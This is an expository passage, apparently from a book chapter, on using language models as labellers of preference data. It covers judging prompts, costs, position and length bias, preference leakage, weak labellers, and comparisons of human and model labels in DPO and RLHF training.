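An external LLM labeller does the job of a human annotator. The developer prompts it with a user's request, one or more responses and a set of criteria, and a program extracts the verdict from the reply. In an early version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model compared responses against a list of written principles. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to general chat data with GPT-4 as the judge.

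### From a judging prompt to a preference pair

Cui and colleagues began with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-7B and included strong and weak models from the same series, so that no single writing style would always go with high quality.

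GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant, required a written reason, and included all four responses together so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard.

A developer still has to turn these scores into pairs. Four responses allow six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 in all. The dataset contains 340,025 pairs, and tied scores would explain the difference. For DPO, developers often keep just one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

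To check the labels, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores alone and used it to predict human choices in four other datasets. Its predictions matched the human choice 65% to 68% of the time, which is within the range of agreement rates between people.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reuses the UltraFeedback prompts with an open-weight judge, Qwen3-235B, which scores each response separately on the same four criteria. The honesty rubric gives 1 to a confident, entirely wrong answer, 3 to "I don't know", and 5 to a confident, correct answer, so the judge can apply it only if it can identify the right answer.

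Separate scores often tie, because judges give so many 4s and 5s. Melikidze and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the five digits, and take the average:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

If the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the score is the weighted average, 4.4. A response with an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5 gets 4.2. If the judge printed only the more likely digit, both responses would get a 4.

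They also stopped the judge from reasoning before it scored. With reasoning, it put all the probability on a single digit for every criterion on 88% of prompts, which brought the ties back, and it was about 15 times slower. On roughly 61,000 pairs with a known preferred response, the averaged scores ranked that response higher 76.7% of the time and never tied. The printed digits ranked it higher 75.4% of the time and tied on 14.7% of pairs. If both percentages are shares of all pairs, the printed digits were wrong on only about 10%, against 23% for the averages, so a developer who can discard ties might prefer the printed digits. On a separate set of human judgements, though, the averages matched people's choices slightly more often (62.7% against 60.4%).

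The main alternative is to show the judge two responses at once. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a Chinese dataset because separate scores often failed to distinguish similar answers. The judge scores both responses for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scores them again with their positions swapped, and each response's two scores are averaged. Suppose response A gets 4.5 and response B 4.25 when A comes first, but A gets 4.0 and B 4.5 when B comes first. The averages are 4.25 for A and 4.375 for B, so B becomes the chosen response, although the first comparison alone would have favoured A.

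### What it costs

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and listed their prices in April 2026. Input prices ranged from $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model, to $5 for Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2. Output tokens usually cost more, so the following estimate assumes $10 per million.

A comparison might use 1,500 input tokens (the instructions, the prompt and both responses), costing 0.3 cents, and 200 output tokens (a short reason and a verdict), costing 0.2 cents. Judging 60,000 pairs in both orders takes 120,000 comparisons and costs $600. Human labels for the same pairs would cost between $78,000 and $93,000, at the $1.30 to $1.55 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

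The estimated total rises to $3,000 if the judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict and the provider bills them as output. The number of comparisons affects the cost even more. Jin and colleagues collected 65 responses to each prompt, which gives 2,080 possible pairs. At half a cent per judgement, judging every pair in both orders would cost $20.80 per prompt. They grouped similar responses and kept one from each of five groups, which leaves ten pairs that would cost 10 cents to judge.

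A developer can also choose which pairs to label, which is the main purpose of *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 models write responses, and a small reward model predicts each response's quality and how uncertain that prediction is. The pipeline then sends the judge two responses that probably differ a lot in quality. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the resulting pairs and measured the change in its average score on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of their new selection methods raised the score by 0.127, compared with 0.037 for the original UltraFeedback pairs. Much of that gain came from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, but the other three benchmarks still improved by 0.083 on average, compared with 0.040 for the original pairs.

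The 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the new methods gave better results than 60,000 selected at random. Methods that looked for the two best responses did badly, because the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. The new methods reduce only the number of labels needed, since 30 models still have to write answers to every prompt.

Published accounts of who labels the data for current models are incomplete. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that developers of the leading proprietary models mostly keep their preference data secret. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 as open models trained on pairs that a language model judged. The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, as described earlier, was built without a judge. NVIDIA was still paying thousands of people to label data in 2025.

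### Licences, and labelling with open models

Besides its price, a proprietary judge comes with licensing restrictions that, according to *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), generally prevent commercial use of its labels. A company that sells access to a chatbot has a reason to stop customers from using it to train a competitor. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a developer has to check those in force when it collects the labels.

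Xu and colleagues propose a way to label with two open models from the same family, one well aligned with human preferences and one less so. Neither model writes a verdict. The method compares the probabilities that the two models assign to a response:

$$r = \log p_S(y) - \log p_W(y)$$

Here $p_S(y)$ and $p_W(y)$ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model give to response $y$ after the prompt.

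Suppose the strong model gives response A a log-probability of −40 and the weak model gives it −52, while response B gets −35 and −38. Subtracting the weak model's log-probability from the strong model's gives A a score of 12 and B a score of 3, so A is the preferred response even though the strong model assigns B a higher probability. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the score has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, except that the weak model doesn't have to be the strong model's starting point.

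Xu and colleagues tried 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with labels that people have verified. The labels were more accurate the more the two models differed in alignment, and were close to random when the models were about equally aligned. Accuracy reached 82.6% with a pair of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and extra instructions for safety, for code and mathematics, and for difficult chat questions. After training on labels from the method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 37.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 22.3%.

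Open models have since become better judges, which weakens the case for this method. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-oss 120B matched 94% of RewardBench's labels when asked directly for a verdict, and the small Qwen 3 8B matched 83%. The scoring may differ in detail, but a developer who wants to avoid a proprietary licence can now get accurate labels by asking an open model directly, subject to that model's own licence.

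### The order of the responses

A judge should pick the same response when the order of the two is reversed. Norman and colleagues tested 16 of their judges for this. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with expert human judgements. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, the median was 17%.

Inconsistent verdicts are more common when the judge is weaker or the material is less familiar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers chatbot answers containing advertising, reports an average inconsistency rate of 31% across eight judges, with none below 24%. For long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found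 that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 79% of pairs in one dataset.

A model that shows little position bias on one kind of text can show a strong bias on another. On the chat answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 had little overall preference for either position. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the model's verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent cases, which leaned much less toward one position.

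The order in which responses are presented matters most when they are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared LLM judges with teachers who had ranked texts by how easy they were for students to understand, and found that the judges were inconsistent mostly on texts the teachers had ranked close together. This limits the damage, because a wrong label on two nearly equal responses is a small error, but DPO doesn't account for how close the responses were.

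The cheapest correction is to randomise the order of the responses. Suppose position decides 17% of verdicts. If the developer always puts the stronger model's response first, all of those labels favour the same model. With random order, about half of them go to the worse response, so roughly 8.5% of all labels are wrong, but the errors favour neither model. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the price but identifies the 17%, which the developer can then drop. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for position raised a judge's consistency from about 60% to 85%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a third approach, which is to train the judge with a reward for giving the same verdict in both orders.

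Repeating a question with the responses in the same order does not help with position bias. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

Scoring each response separately avoids bias from the order of the responses, but the prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the order of that list as another possible source of position bias, and rotates the scores so that each appears equally often in every position.

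### Length, and what a constant bias does

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that LLM judges prefer longer answers. The correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers was below 0.011 for all 21 models. Studies from around 2023 had attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to such effects. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one judging prompt. Their measure also doesn't account for quality, so it could have missed a preference for length if the longer answers were often worse.

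Even so, length is a convenient example of what any constant bias does to a dataset. Take a judge that scores responses by

$$s = q + 0.5\,\ell$$

where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length. Both follow a normal distribution, are independent of each other, and are measured in standard deviations from the average response. The standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} = 1.118$. The higher of two random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. The response that the judge chooses is therefore above the average response by

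$$\frac{0.564}{1.118} = 0.50 \text{ in quality} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.564}{1.118} = 0.25 \text{ in length}$$

An unbiased judge's choices would be 0.56 above average in quality and no longer than average. The rejected response is as far below average as the chosen one is above it, so the gaps between the two are twice as large.

This judge picks the lower-quality response in about 15% of pairs, close to the 16% error rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors. If the contractors' errors are random, the responses they choose are only 0.38 above average in quality, but not longer than average. The judge's labels contain more information about quality, because its mistakes fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, but they also teach the target model to write longer responses.

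Collecting more labels does not remove that drift. Random mistakes in the contractors' data increasingly cancel out as the dataset grows, but more labels from the judge give a more precise estimate of quality plus half of length. The chosen responses stay 0.25 above average in length whether there are a thousand pairs or a million. A second judge helps only if its bias is different.

A developer who knows the size of the bias can subtract it from the scores. Subtracting 0.3 times the length instead of 0.5 would still cut the drift from 0.25 to 0.11, but subtracting too much would favour short answers. The right amount is hard to estimate because longer answers are sometimes better, and the developer can't tell from the judge's choices alone how much of its preference for them is justified. Using only pairs of similar length avoids the need for an estimate but means discarding many pairs.

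The judge in this example would have a correlation of about 0.36 on the measure Norman and colleagues used, so its bias is far larger than any they found. The same arithmetic applies to other traits a judge might favour, such as formatting, a confident tone, or a style like its own.

### Favouring related models

Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) tested whether a judge model favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

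If GPT-4o rates its own student above Gemini's, the student may simply be better. Li and colleagues therefore compared how the two judges rated the same student. Their score takes the win rate $w_{\text{own}}$ that a student gets from its related judge and the average $\bar w$ of the win rates from both judges:

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}$$

They then average the result over the two students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons before its own judge and 38% before the other, the score is 24%. These are the results, averaged over two benchmarks:

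| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | Gemini and Llama | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the two judges and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences and each favoured the other's student as much as its own. The measure can't detect a bias that both judges share.

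Li and colleagues call the effect preference leakage. They expect it when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, when one learned from the other, or when both belong to the same family. The effect grew with the share of the training data that the related model wrote. Their main experiment used 2024 models and trained the students on example answers instead of preference labels, so it doesn't measure how large the effect would be after DPO.

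A preference dataset can include responses written by the same model that labels them. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. Jin and colleagues made sure that every prompt had a response from GPT-4, and used only GPT-4's labels in the final dataset. If a judge prefers text like its own, training on its labels will push the model towards such text, and an evaluation by the same judge will count the change as an improvement.

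The simplest precaution is to keep models related to the judge out of the response pool and to evaluate the trained model with an unrelated judge. The agreement figures in Jin and colleagues' *TaP* give reason for caution about using a panel of judges from different companies as another solution. *TaP* compared GPT-4, five open models and three doctoral students on 300 pairs. The models agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, the students agreed with one another on 77% to 80%, and agreement between a model and a student ranged from 74% to 90%.

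Models can share errors, as human annotators do, particularly since companies train them on similar text and often on one another's outputs. A vote among the models would not correct those shared errors. Agreement of about 93% would imply that each model was wrong on just 4% of pairs, and that the students supplied most of the noise, only if the models' errors were independent.

### Questions that are hard for the judge

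A judge that cannot solve a problem has to choose between two solutions by how convincing they look, as a hurried contractor does. The results from Norman and colleagues show how much this depends on the model. The columns give the share of verdicts that match the benchmark's labels:

| Judge | Input price per million tokens | Chat answers (MT-Bench) | Hard questions (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
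| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 83% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.90 | 84% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 8B | $0.20 | 81% | 65% |

The judges perform almost the same on chat answers, but on hard questions the best are wrong about one time in 25 and the worst about one time in three, compared with half the time for guessing. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people on chat could easily pick Llama 3.3 70B, then use it to label mathematics. Price is also a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-oss 120B did better on the hard questions than several models that cost more than ten times as much. These figures come from models with any built-in reasoning switched off, so some might do better with it on.

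Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement exaggerates how good the judges are. Gemini's agreement on chat answers is 85%, but its Cohen's kappa is only 0.51. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance doesn't seem to explain all of it. With three equally common labels (first response, second response, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out. Judges and people seem to agree fairly well on which response is better, but much less on whether there is a real difference. The second disagreement matters less to a developer who needs only clear pairs.

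High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee useful labels. Melikidze and colleagues considered a specialised reward model that scored higher than Qwen3-235B on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench. In their early experiments, its labels produced significantly worse models, so they went back to Qwen. Reward models also often disagree with an LLM judge's labels. Djuhera and colleagues checked UltraFeedback and three other open datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A developer should treat the labels it disagreed with as doubtful but not necessarily wrong, since the reward model also makes mistakes.

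When a task has a checkable answer, a program or a reference solution is a better labeller than any of these LLM judges. For other tasks, the remedy is a stronger judge, which gets harder to find as the model being trained approaches the best available models in capability.

### Preferences that the judge does not share

A judge that accurately predicts what most people like can still mislabel the preferences of the people a model is meant to serve. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for this problem in the activations of small open models, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They fed the models chosen and rejected responses from widely used preference datasets and found that the two groups produced measurably different activations on average. The difference existed before any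 preference training and tended to grow with it.

PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, showed the opposite pattern. When Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by users' location and age, the difference was visible in models trained only to predict text, and shrank or disappeared in their developers' fine-tuned versions. They conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a preference can be harder to find in a model's activations without the model's verdicts being wrong.

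Their alternative needs a small number of labels from the people concerned:

1. Collect up to 500 labelled pairs from the target group.
2. Run the responses through the target model and record activations from its middle layers.
3. Fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate chosen responses from rejected ones.
4. Use the probe to label up to 50,000 new pairs, and train the model on those.

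At Banerjee and colleagues' estimated price, 500 human labels would cost $650 to $775. The researchers compared the probe with open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters used as ordinary judges. On Anthropic's human-labelled data, every judge scored near chance, between 47% and 51%, while the probe scored 57% to 62%. On UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model, the largest judge was right on 71% of pairs and a probe in the smallest model on 62%. On Nectar, also labelled by a language model, the figures were 90% and 75%. The larger judges therefore reproduced another model's labels well but did no better than chance on human labels.

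The judging prompt or the size of the models may partly explain that contrast. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on GPT-4's scores, and it predicted 67% of the human choices in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, so a model's labels can reflect what those annotators wanted. Galatolo and Beloucif also suggest that their probe is near the limit, since Anthropic's annotators agreed with one another only 63% of the time. But that agreement rate implies that each annotator errs about 25% of the time, so a perfect labeller would match about 75% of their labels, which leaves considerable room for improvement.

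Galatolo and Beloucif report that models trained on the probe's labels consistently beat models trained directly on the same 500 human labels. They ran this test on the standard datasets and used a language model to judge the results. People from the groups in PRISM would need to judge whether the method serves them better.

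## Do human labels or model labels train the better model?

A fair comparison of two labellers uses the same prompts and response pairs and changes only the labels. Both training runs should start from the same model, with equal effort spent tuning settings such as $\beta$. Whoever judges the finished models should be independent of both labellers.

Even if one labeller is noticeably more accurate than another, a few hundred test comparisons may not be enough to detect a difference between the models trained on their labels. If the two labellers agree on 75% of pairs, their datasets differ only on the other 25%, and many of those pairs will be close calls on which a wrong label does little harm.

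### Comparisons judged by people

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, comes closest to this design. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model as the labeller. The researchers took three datasets that people had already labelled: summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs. They then fitted one reward model to each set of labels and used it to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People judged the resulting answers on about 2,000 items, with three raters per item.

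| Task and measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, the model-labelled one won 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. Length mattered more than the choice of labeller. Training on either set of labels made the model write longer summaries, and adjusting for length removes more than half of either model's lead over the starting model.

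Harmlessness is the exception, where the model trained on model labels did clearly better than the one trained on human labels. The starting model's answers were rated harmless 64% of the time. Raters judged only whether each answer was harmless, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two trained models people would rather use.

The study's comparison was unfair in a few ways, some of which may have helped the model labels. Lee and colleagues chose the labelling prompt for each task by testing several against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels, so their AI labels depended on some human labelling. PaLM 2 also gave a probability for each response, such as 60% against 40%, so the reward model could learn how close the pair was, while the human labels showed only which response was preferred. But human raters probably share some tastes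 and blind spots with human annotators, which would favour the human labels. The tie on summaries and helpful dialogue is therefore fairly convincing, at least for models of that period.

The reward model fitted to human labels was better than the one fitted to model labels at predicting human choices it had not seen. Its accuracy was 79% against 74% on summaries and 76% against 68% on helpful dialogue, but people saw no such gap between the finished models.

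### When the judge resembles the labeller

Few studies pay people to judge the finished models. Lambert points out that the same tools made both model labelling and large-scale evaluation cheap, so developers often use one language model, or two closely related ones, to label the data and to judge the trained model. This makes the evaluation circular, because the judge gives higher scores to a model that has learned the judge's own preferences.

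This can reverse a result. The biased judge from the earlier example scores a response by adding half its length to its quality. It chooses responses that are 0.50 above average in quality and 0.25 above average in length, while an unbiased labeller chooses responses that are 0.56 above average in quality and average in length. Suppose that each trained model writes like the responses its labeller chose. If the biased judge then evaluates both models, the model trained on its labels gets $0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.63$ and the other gets 0.56, so the model with lower quality scores higher.

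Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) had this problem in *The Paradox of Preference*, which compared human labels with labels from GPT-4-Turbo. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with DPO on each set of labels and had GPT-4 grade the answers on MT-Bench. The model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels scored 6.99, and the one trained on human labels scored 6.72, slightly below the starting model's 6.75. With IPO, a variant of DPO meant to limit overfitting, the model trained on human labels scored higher (5.48 against 5.13), but both models scored well below the starting model.

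Devanathan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 might favour the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels, so they asked three in-house annotators to compare the two DPO models without knowing which was which. The annotators preferred the GPT-4-Turbo-labelled model on 63 of 160 prompts and the human-labelled one on 46, with 51 ties. This result agrees with GPT-4's scores, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

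Their other experiments give stronger reasons for doubt. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the GPT-4-Turbo pairs, which leaves no information in the labels, the score still rose from the starting model's 6.75 to 7.08. With three quarters of the pairs swapped, so that most labels were backwards, it was 6.98. The accuracy of the labels can't explain either gain.

The model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels also lost its lead under small changes to the set-up. With half the data, it scored 6.88 and the model trained on human labels scored 6.90. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the human labels, that model's score rose from 6.72 to 7.18, higher than any model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels. They did not tune $\beta$ for GPT-4-Turbo's labels, so this time the comparison favours the human labels, but it shows that the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than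 the choice of labeller. The study therefore doesn't show that model labels are better.

### Labels from a much smaller model

Developers usually look for a labeller at least as capable as the target model. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, instead used OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to label data for target models ten to a hundred times larger.

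These labels still depended on human annotation. Tao and Li started with about 100,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs and, in what appears to be their main experiment, trained the small model on half of them, then had it choose between the responses in the other half. They trained two versions of each target model on that second half, one with the small model's labels and the other with the original human labels, and scored the answers with a separate reward model.

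OPT-1.3B scored an average of 4.84 when trained on the small model's labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels. For OPT-13B, the scores were 6.91 and 6.69. Using larger labellers trained in the same way made little difference for OPT-1.3B, which scored 4.78 with labels from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4.91 with labels from an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which received only a judging prompt. Training on this kind of label seems to have mattered more than the labeller's general ability.

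The gap between 4.84 and 4.63 is small for this experiment, in which the score for human labels alone ranged from 4.37 to 4.74 as Tao and Li changed how much of the data went to training the labeller. With a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,250 human labels, the small model's labels scored slightly lower than human labels (4.31 against 4.37). GPT-4, which is unrelated to the small labeller, compared answers on 100 prompts and rated the two kinds of model about equally good, which supports a tie.

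The experiment is also not very sensitive to labels. The small model's labels matched the human choice on 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained a model only on the pairs where the two differed, using the small model's choice, so every label was wrong by the human standard. The score still rose by 1.79 over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 for the full set. This is partly because each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and a base model learns a lot from any reasonable answer. Many of the disputed pairs were also close, and the reward model scored the small model's choice higher in 44% of them.

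An agreement rate of 60.6% sounds poor, but by the earlier estimate Anthropic's annotators were themselves right on only 75% of pairs. If a labeller is right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent of theirs, it matches a human label with probability

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p)$$

Setting this equal to 0.606 gives $p = 0.71$, which would make the small model nearly as accurate as one annotator. This is plausible because a model fitted to tens of thousands of labels averages out the random mistakes of many annotators, though not the errors they share.

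Human evaluations give some independent support for using weaker labellers. Lee and colleagues repeated their summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, the same size as the model being trained. It matched human choices on 63% of pairs, compared with 78% for PaLM 2 Large. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, it picked the same position 56% of the time, though the researchers averaged its verdicts over both orders. People still preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, not significantly less than the 71% with the large labeller.

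A labeller therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the target model, at least for everyday chat and short summaries, but it does have to be accurate on the pairs it labels. On school mathematics, the classifiers that Ye and colleagues built from small models were too unreliable for DPO to help the larger target models, even though those models had room to improve.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

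A labeller that produces a score for each response also shows how sure it is of its choice. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use this to decide how much each pair should count. They give a small model a single numerical output and fit it to human labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes it a small reward model. It then labels the remaining pairs, and each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

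$$C = 2\left(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the response it prefers and the one it rejects. A gap of 0.2 between the scores gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Pairs on which the labeller is guessing have almost no influence.

In most of the experiments, people had labelled 30% of the data, which is about 21,000 of the 70,781 pairs in Anthropic's combined dataset. Afzali and colleagues report the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than the same model's answer before DPO. They tested eight target models of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters on Anthropic's data and Reddit summaries. In 14 of the 16 cases, training on the weighted labels gave a higher share than training on human labels for the same pairs.

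One exception is when OPT-125M labels Anthropic's combined data for OPT-1.3B. The model trained on weighted labels scored 69.9%, compared with 71.5% for human labels, or 71.9% for human labels on the whole dataset. For the same pair of models, weighted labels scored higher than human labels when Afzali and colleagues used the helpful and harmless dialogues separately. In another experiment, they report a score of 70.3% for weighted labels based on 20% of the human annotations and 69.7% for the full set of annotations. This 0.6-point difference is between single training runs, and scores on different parts of the test set typically varied by one to five points.

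The scores also need careful reading because each measures improvement over a model's own baseline. Before DPO, Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the responses its labeller chose, so the baselines can differ, and a larger improvement does not always mean a better model. They compared the finished models directly for one target, Qwen2.5-7B, and the reward model scored the weighted version's answers higher on more than half of the prompts in each of four datasets. Their UltraFeedback results don't test human labels, because GPT-4 produced the labels listed there as "human".

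Most of the gain seems to come from choosing pairs, not from having a better labeller. Before introducing the weights, Afzali and colleagues tried simply keeping the pairs on which the small model was most confident. These are the average scores over the helpful, harmless and combined data:

| Labels used for training | OPT-125M labelling for OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B labelling for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
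| Human, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Small model, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Small model, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

When all the pairs were used, the small model's labels were about as useful as human labels. Performance jumped when the doubtful pairs were removed, which is consistent with what Yeh and Li found when they removed suspicious pairs from human-labelled data. A fair test of the labellers would apply the same weights to human labels, which might well benefit just as much.

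The evaluation is also a problem, because the reward models that grade the results may miss the same things as the small labeller. The labeller is a reward model fitted to human preferences, and so, broadly, are the graders. Comparisons by GPT-4 gave similar results, so the finding is less likely to be purely circular, but no people took part in the evaluation.

The small labeller also worked only on the kind of responses it had learned from. Afzali and colleagues had it label new responses from the target model throughout training, which differed from the old set it had learned to judge, and the score on Anthropic's data was 55%. With a ready-made reward model of the same size, the score was 85%, so the labeller's small size can't explain the failure.

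### Dividing the pairs between people and a model

Training a weak labeller on human labels is already a mixed scheme, since people label 20% to 50% of the pairs and the labeller does the rest. These studies divided the pairs at random, but a developer could instead send people the pairs that the labeller is likely to get wrong.

Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 pairs are clear and 3,000 are close. The model is right on 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones, and people are right on 90% and 70%. The options compare as follows:

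| Who labels what | Human labels needed | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels everything | 0 | 1,550 |
| People label everything | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| People label a random 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,565 |
| People label the 3,000 close pairs | 3,000 | 1,250 |

Routing removes about a fifth of the model's errors. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimated price, the 3,000 human labels would cost $3,900 to $4,650. Routing reduces errors only if people are more accurate than the model on the close pairs, which are hard for it. If people are also right on only 60% of those pairs, the error count goes back to 1,550, the same as without routing.

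Pairs that are hard for one labeller tend to be hard for others. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which response was better in each of 200 pairs. On average, GPT-4 gave its most common answer 84% of the time where the small labeller and people had agreed, and 66% of the time where they had disagreed (50% would be an even split). The hard pairs are also the ones on which a correct label matters least. A developer would do better to send people the pairs that depend on information the model lacks, such as what a particular group of users wants, than to send every pair the model labels with low confidence.

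Getting both kinds of label for everything doesn't obviously help either. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human-labelled and model-labelled summaries together. The model trained with it won 71% of comparisons with the starting model, not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. They suggest it might work better to train on model labels first and then collect human labels on the improved model's responses, or to use far more model labels than human ones.

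Developers can also use a small sample of human labels to correct the model's labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a biased stand-in for human ones, and describes recent work that combines many AI labels with a few good human labels and gives mathematical guarantees of recovering human preferences. In the simplest version, people label a random sample of the pairs the model has labelled, and the developer estimates the model's bias from the differences. A judge that overrates length, for example, would disagree with people mostly when it picks the longer response.

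Any such scheme depends on which pairs people label. Afzali and colleagues trained a labeller on human data in which 80% of the pairs concerned helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, then used it to label an evenly divided set of pairs for the target model. The imbalance in the labeller's training data carried over to the target model, which scored 3.5 points higher on helpfulness and 4.4 points lower on harmlessness than when the labeller was trained on an even mixture.

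### How far the results extend to other tasks

These comparisons mostly cover casual chat and short summaries, which a layperson can judge in a minute or two. Questions that need some expertise are less well tested. Afzali and colleagues used posts from four Reddit communities, on academic life, baking, engineering and philosophy, with readers' votes as the human labels. Training on human labels scored 53.9% on average and training on weighted model labels scored 56.6%, where 50% means that DPO brought no improvement. Lee and colleagues had already used the larger dataset that these posts come from, and found that neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after a correction for length. Because neither kind helped much, these results are weak evidence about which is better.

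On hard questions with a right answer, the result should depend heavily on which model does the labelling, because the judges in Norman and colleagues' tests differed widely in accuracy. The model labellers in the training experiments above tied with human annotators, but they were released between 2022 and 2024, and the best current judges would probably do better on such questions. A comparison with specialists would be more informative than one with crowdworkers, who are unlikely to have improved since then.

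Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, because a labeller's biases could do serious harm there. NVIDIA's dataset excludes medical and legal advice, so a developer who wants expert labels on those subjects may have to commission them.

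## What does it mean to say that outside labels miss the target model's own preferences?

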